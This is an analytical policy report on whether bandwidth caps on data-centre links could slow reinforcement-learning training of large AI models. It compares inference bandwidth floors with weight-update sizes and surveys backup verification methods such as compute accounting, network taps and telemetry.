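How much worse depends on how far RL can make up for a weaker base. In the experiments with fixed compute budgets, extra RL couldn't make up for poor pretraining in a small model. Cursor's Composer 2 is a useful check at full scale, because it started from Kimi K2.5 and then went through further pretraining and RL. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the score rose from 36.0 to 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark and from 47.3 to 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. On SWE-bench Multilingual,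 a public test of fixing software in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7, barely above the 73.0 that Moonshot AI reports for the base model. The gains were largest on the work Cursor trained for, which fits Ord's view that RL teaches narrow skills.

Cursor's case also shows that a developer doesn't need to do its own pretraining if a good open model is available. The term (1 − s) × k then shrinks to whatever further pretraining the developer wants to do. A link cap would mainly restrain developers trying to build a better base model than any they could download. The cap may still be worthwhile, since those developers are at the frontier, but its effect would be narrower than slowing AI training in general.

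### The floor that inference sets

A regulator can't lower a cap indefinitely, because most proposals aim to let companies keep serving users. Ordinary service needs up to 20 KB/s per GPU, based on Sarbakysh and Moskvin's upper estimate of 10,000 tokens a second per GPU and two bytes per token.

The reference fleet's plain-text rollouts need 500 × 8 bytes per second per chip, or 4 KB/s, which is a fifth of that floor. Synthetic data needs half as much. These ratios are the same for a rack or a whole campus because both the allowance and the text grow with the number of chips. A cap that permits normal service therefore also permits rollouts and synthetic data. Router-replay records are an exception because, at two bytes per choice, they need about 480 KB/s per chip, or 24 times the floor.

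Weight updates differ because their size depends on the model and not on the number of chips. A small group of chips has a small allowance and still needs the entire delta:

delivery time = delta size ÷ (chips in the group × 20 KB/s)

| Group of chips behind the cap | Inference floor | Time for a 20 GB delta | Time for a 2 TB gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack of 72 | 1.4 MB/s | 3.9 hours | 16 days |
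| Hall of 1,000 | 20 MB/s | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| Site of 10,000 | 200 MB/s | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

A site-level cap that leaves room for inference is 1.6 Gbit/s, which lets deltas through easily. That cap would still slow pretraining tenfold if the sites merged every 100 steps without compression, and far more if they used data parallelism. A rack-level cap set by the same rule delays each delta by 23 of the reference run's steps. Weight updates are therefore the part of RL that a cap can still constrain, but only if it applies to fairly small groups of chips.

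Hu and colleagues warn that sending weights can become a dominant bottleneck when the learner and the fleet are in different data centres. A link cap would deliberately recreate the conditions they were trying to avoid.

These phases escape link caps, which makes them difficult to regulate. The 3.9-hour transfer time assumes a 20 GB delta, but published measurements imply a delta of about 2 GB to 82 GB for a model of this size. At the rack's bandwidth floor, sending that would take between 23 minutes and 16 hours. The low end comes from fleets that run in 8-bit formats.

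Better encoding will shrink deltas further. In the *NeMo-DCR* tests on a 120-billion-parameter model, with 3% of values changed, each changed value took about 1.6 bytes to send, half the 3.2 bytes assumed for the reference run. The saving comes from sending the bitwise difference between the old and new values, which is mostly zeros and compresses well. Hu and colleagues also see room for better compression, since the same weights tend to change repeatedly.

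The bandwidth inference needs, and so the floor for a cap, is rising. Scher and Thiergart's 2024 figure is 85 KB/s for 128 GPUs, or 0.7 KB/s per GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 2026 figure per GPU is 30 times higher. The figures are for different models and hardware, so the ratio is only a rough guide to progress. Even so, a regulator who kept the cap in line with inference would have allowed weights to move about 30 times faster within two years.

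Image uploads also raise the minimum bandwidth a cap must allow. At the 60 MB/s that Lucid Computing considers possible for a rack handling many image requests, a 20 GB delta would arrive in under six minutes.

Other factors could make a link cap more restrictive. Scher and Thiergart point out that text compresses well below 17 bits per token, so a regulator could require compression and set the cap lower. Deltas are already compressed, so they would take proportionally longer to send. Larger models also have larger deltas, and because they run more slowly on each chip, they lower the inference floor.

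Whichever effect is larger, the right cap would keep changing. Scher and Thiergart say one advantage of setting limits in networking equipment is that operators can change them without replacing chips. They acknowledge that this would also make it easy for a country to abandon the limits.

### Do caps bind on reinforcement learning?

Most of the disagreement about link caps is over what kind of training people expect them to stop. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call network limits a promising approach that needs more research. They estimate that an engineering team could install simple software monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks. Their list of drawbacks includes RL, which they left for future work.

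Some verification researchers, however, doubt that limits on communication alone would slow training much once RL makes up most of it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, cites Ramiah and colleagues' warning that networking restrictions are "increasingly questionable" because large-scale training now needs a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. The review itself predicts that large training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

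Both cited objections concern pretraining, or k in the model above, where merging every 100 steps cuts bandwidth a hundredfold. The concern about RL is separate and in some ways stronger. It doesn't depend on any new method, since Cursor has already spread the RL of a trillion-parameter model across continents.

Fireworks AI sells RL infrastructure, so it has a commercial interest in saying that distance doesn't matter. In *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, it reports that new weights reach rollout clusters around the world within a few minutes over ordinary network links. It also acknowledges that its system doesn't remove staleness, and that the training algorithm has to tolerate some of it. Under a rack-level cap, the same updates would take hours, so Fireworks AI's experience is strong evidence about loose caps but not about tight ones.

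The sceptics are right about caps between sites, because any cap that leaves enough bandwidth to serve users also lets rollouts and weight deltas through. The case is less settled for caps around racks, which would hinder the learner and delay the fleet's new weights by hours. How much that delay matters depends on how long rollouts take and how much staleness large models can tolerate.

Rack-level caps would also burden other users. Lucid Computing's design, which caps each rack, would require racks to do nothing except answer requests. The company expects little trouble for services that simply generate text, but much more for interactive debugging, fine-tuning and research on custom software, all of which would have to move elsewhere. Since experiments take up most of a frontier developer's research compute, a cap of this kind would constrain much more than final training runs.

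### What could back up a cap

Because a link cap must leave enough bandwidth for inference, proposals for covering RL mostly add another kind of check. The simplest is to limit incoming and outgoing data separately. Scher and Thiergart recommend setting each limit according to the pod's declared workload. Their example is chips that generate long answers, which need very little outgoing bandwidth because they generate text slowly.

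The same idea works better against weight updates if the cap applies to incoming data. Suppose a rack writes 36,000 tokens a second and reads as many as it writes. At two bytes per token, it needs 72 KB/s of incoming traffic, and at that rate a 20 GB delta would take more than three days to arrive. But coding agents and search tools read far more than they write, so their racks would need a much higher incoming limit, which would also let the delta arrive faster.

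A limit on total volume fits RL traffic more closely than a limit on speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that loading a model moves data in only one direction, unlike exchanging gradients. A company serving users loads a new model occasionally, whereas an RL fleet needs new weights throughout the run. If regulators allowed one fast transfer every 48 hours, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for loading models, a fleet that relied on it would fall behind by up to 288 of the reference run's steps, and nobody has shown that a large model can learn from data that old. It may therefore be better to restrict how often a site loads new weights than how fast its link is.

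Compute accounting doesn't involve the network. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which each data centre keeps a record of what its chips do. A verifier checks parts of the record, for example by rerunning some of the declared work in a facility both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a similar treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit the number of operations used in training, and enforce the limit by tracking chips and verifying how their owners use them. They think the proposal would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that advances in AI methods could weaken it and the political will doesn't yet exist.

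This kind of accounting covers RL only if it counts the inference used to generate rollouts. If it does, the growth of RL doesn't weaken the limit, because generating a token for training takes the same number of operations whether or not the token crosses a capped link. However, RL performs far fewer operations per chip-hour than pretraining, so a ceiling on chip-hours would limit the two more evenly than a ceiling on operations.

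Checks on what inference chips are running could distinguish rollouts from answers to users. Cankaya describes how network taps could support such checks. A tap copies the traffic, then records a timestamp and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the content, while the operator keeps the content itself. The verifier can later ask for selected pieces and compare them with the work the operator declared.

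Cankaya estimates that taps at the edge of a data centre would add less than 0.01% to its upfront cost, compared with 0.2% to 1.5% for taps on the links inside. For a $10 billion site, that is under $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. The edge is also the useful place to tap for RL between sites, because rollouts and weight updates both cross it. Taps on the storage network could also show which model weights a cluster loads, which would reveal a fleet that keeps changing its model.

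Lucid Computing's design leaves RL inside a single rack to a second phase, in which a verifier would rerun a sample of requests and compare the answers. This phase comes later because GPUs don't always produce identical output from identical input, and because the verifier's machines would need access to the model's weights and users' data in a form that both sides trusted. None of these methods is ready to deploy at scale, and Cankaya lists further open questions, including how much hidden communication would remain possible and whether manufacturers could produce enough secure taps.

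Other methods look for training without reading network traffic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of the papers it presented in 2026 lists one on detecting hidden training from telemetry, the routine measurements that chips report as they run. Telemetry should be more useful for finding learners than for finding fleets, because a fleet's chips really are doing inference.

Another paper in the summary covers more than 20 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, including international search warrants, automated reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. It highlights whistleblower protections, which are easy to introduce and require no technical development. These protections have a particular advantage for RL, because the people who run a rollout fleet know what it is for.
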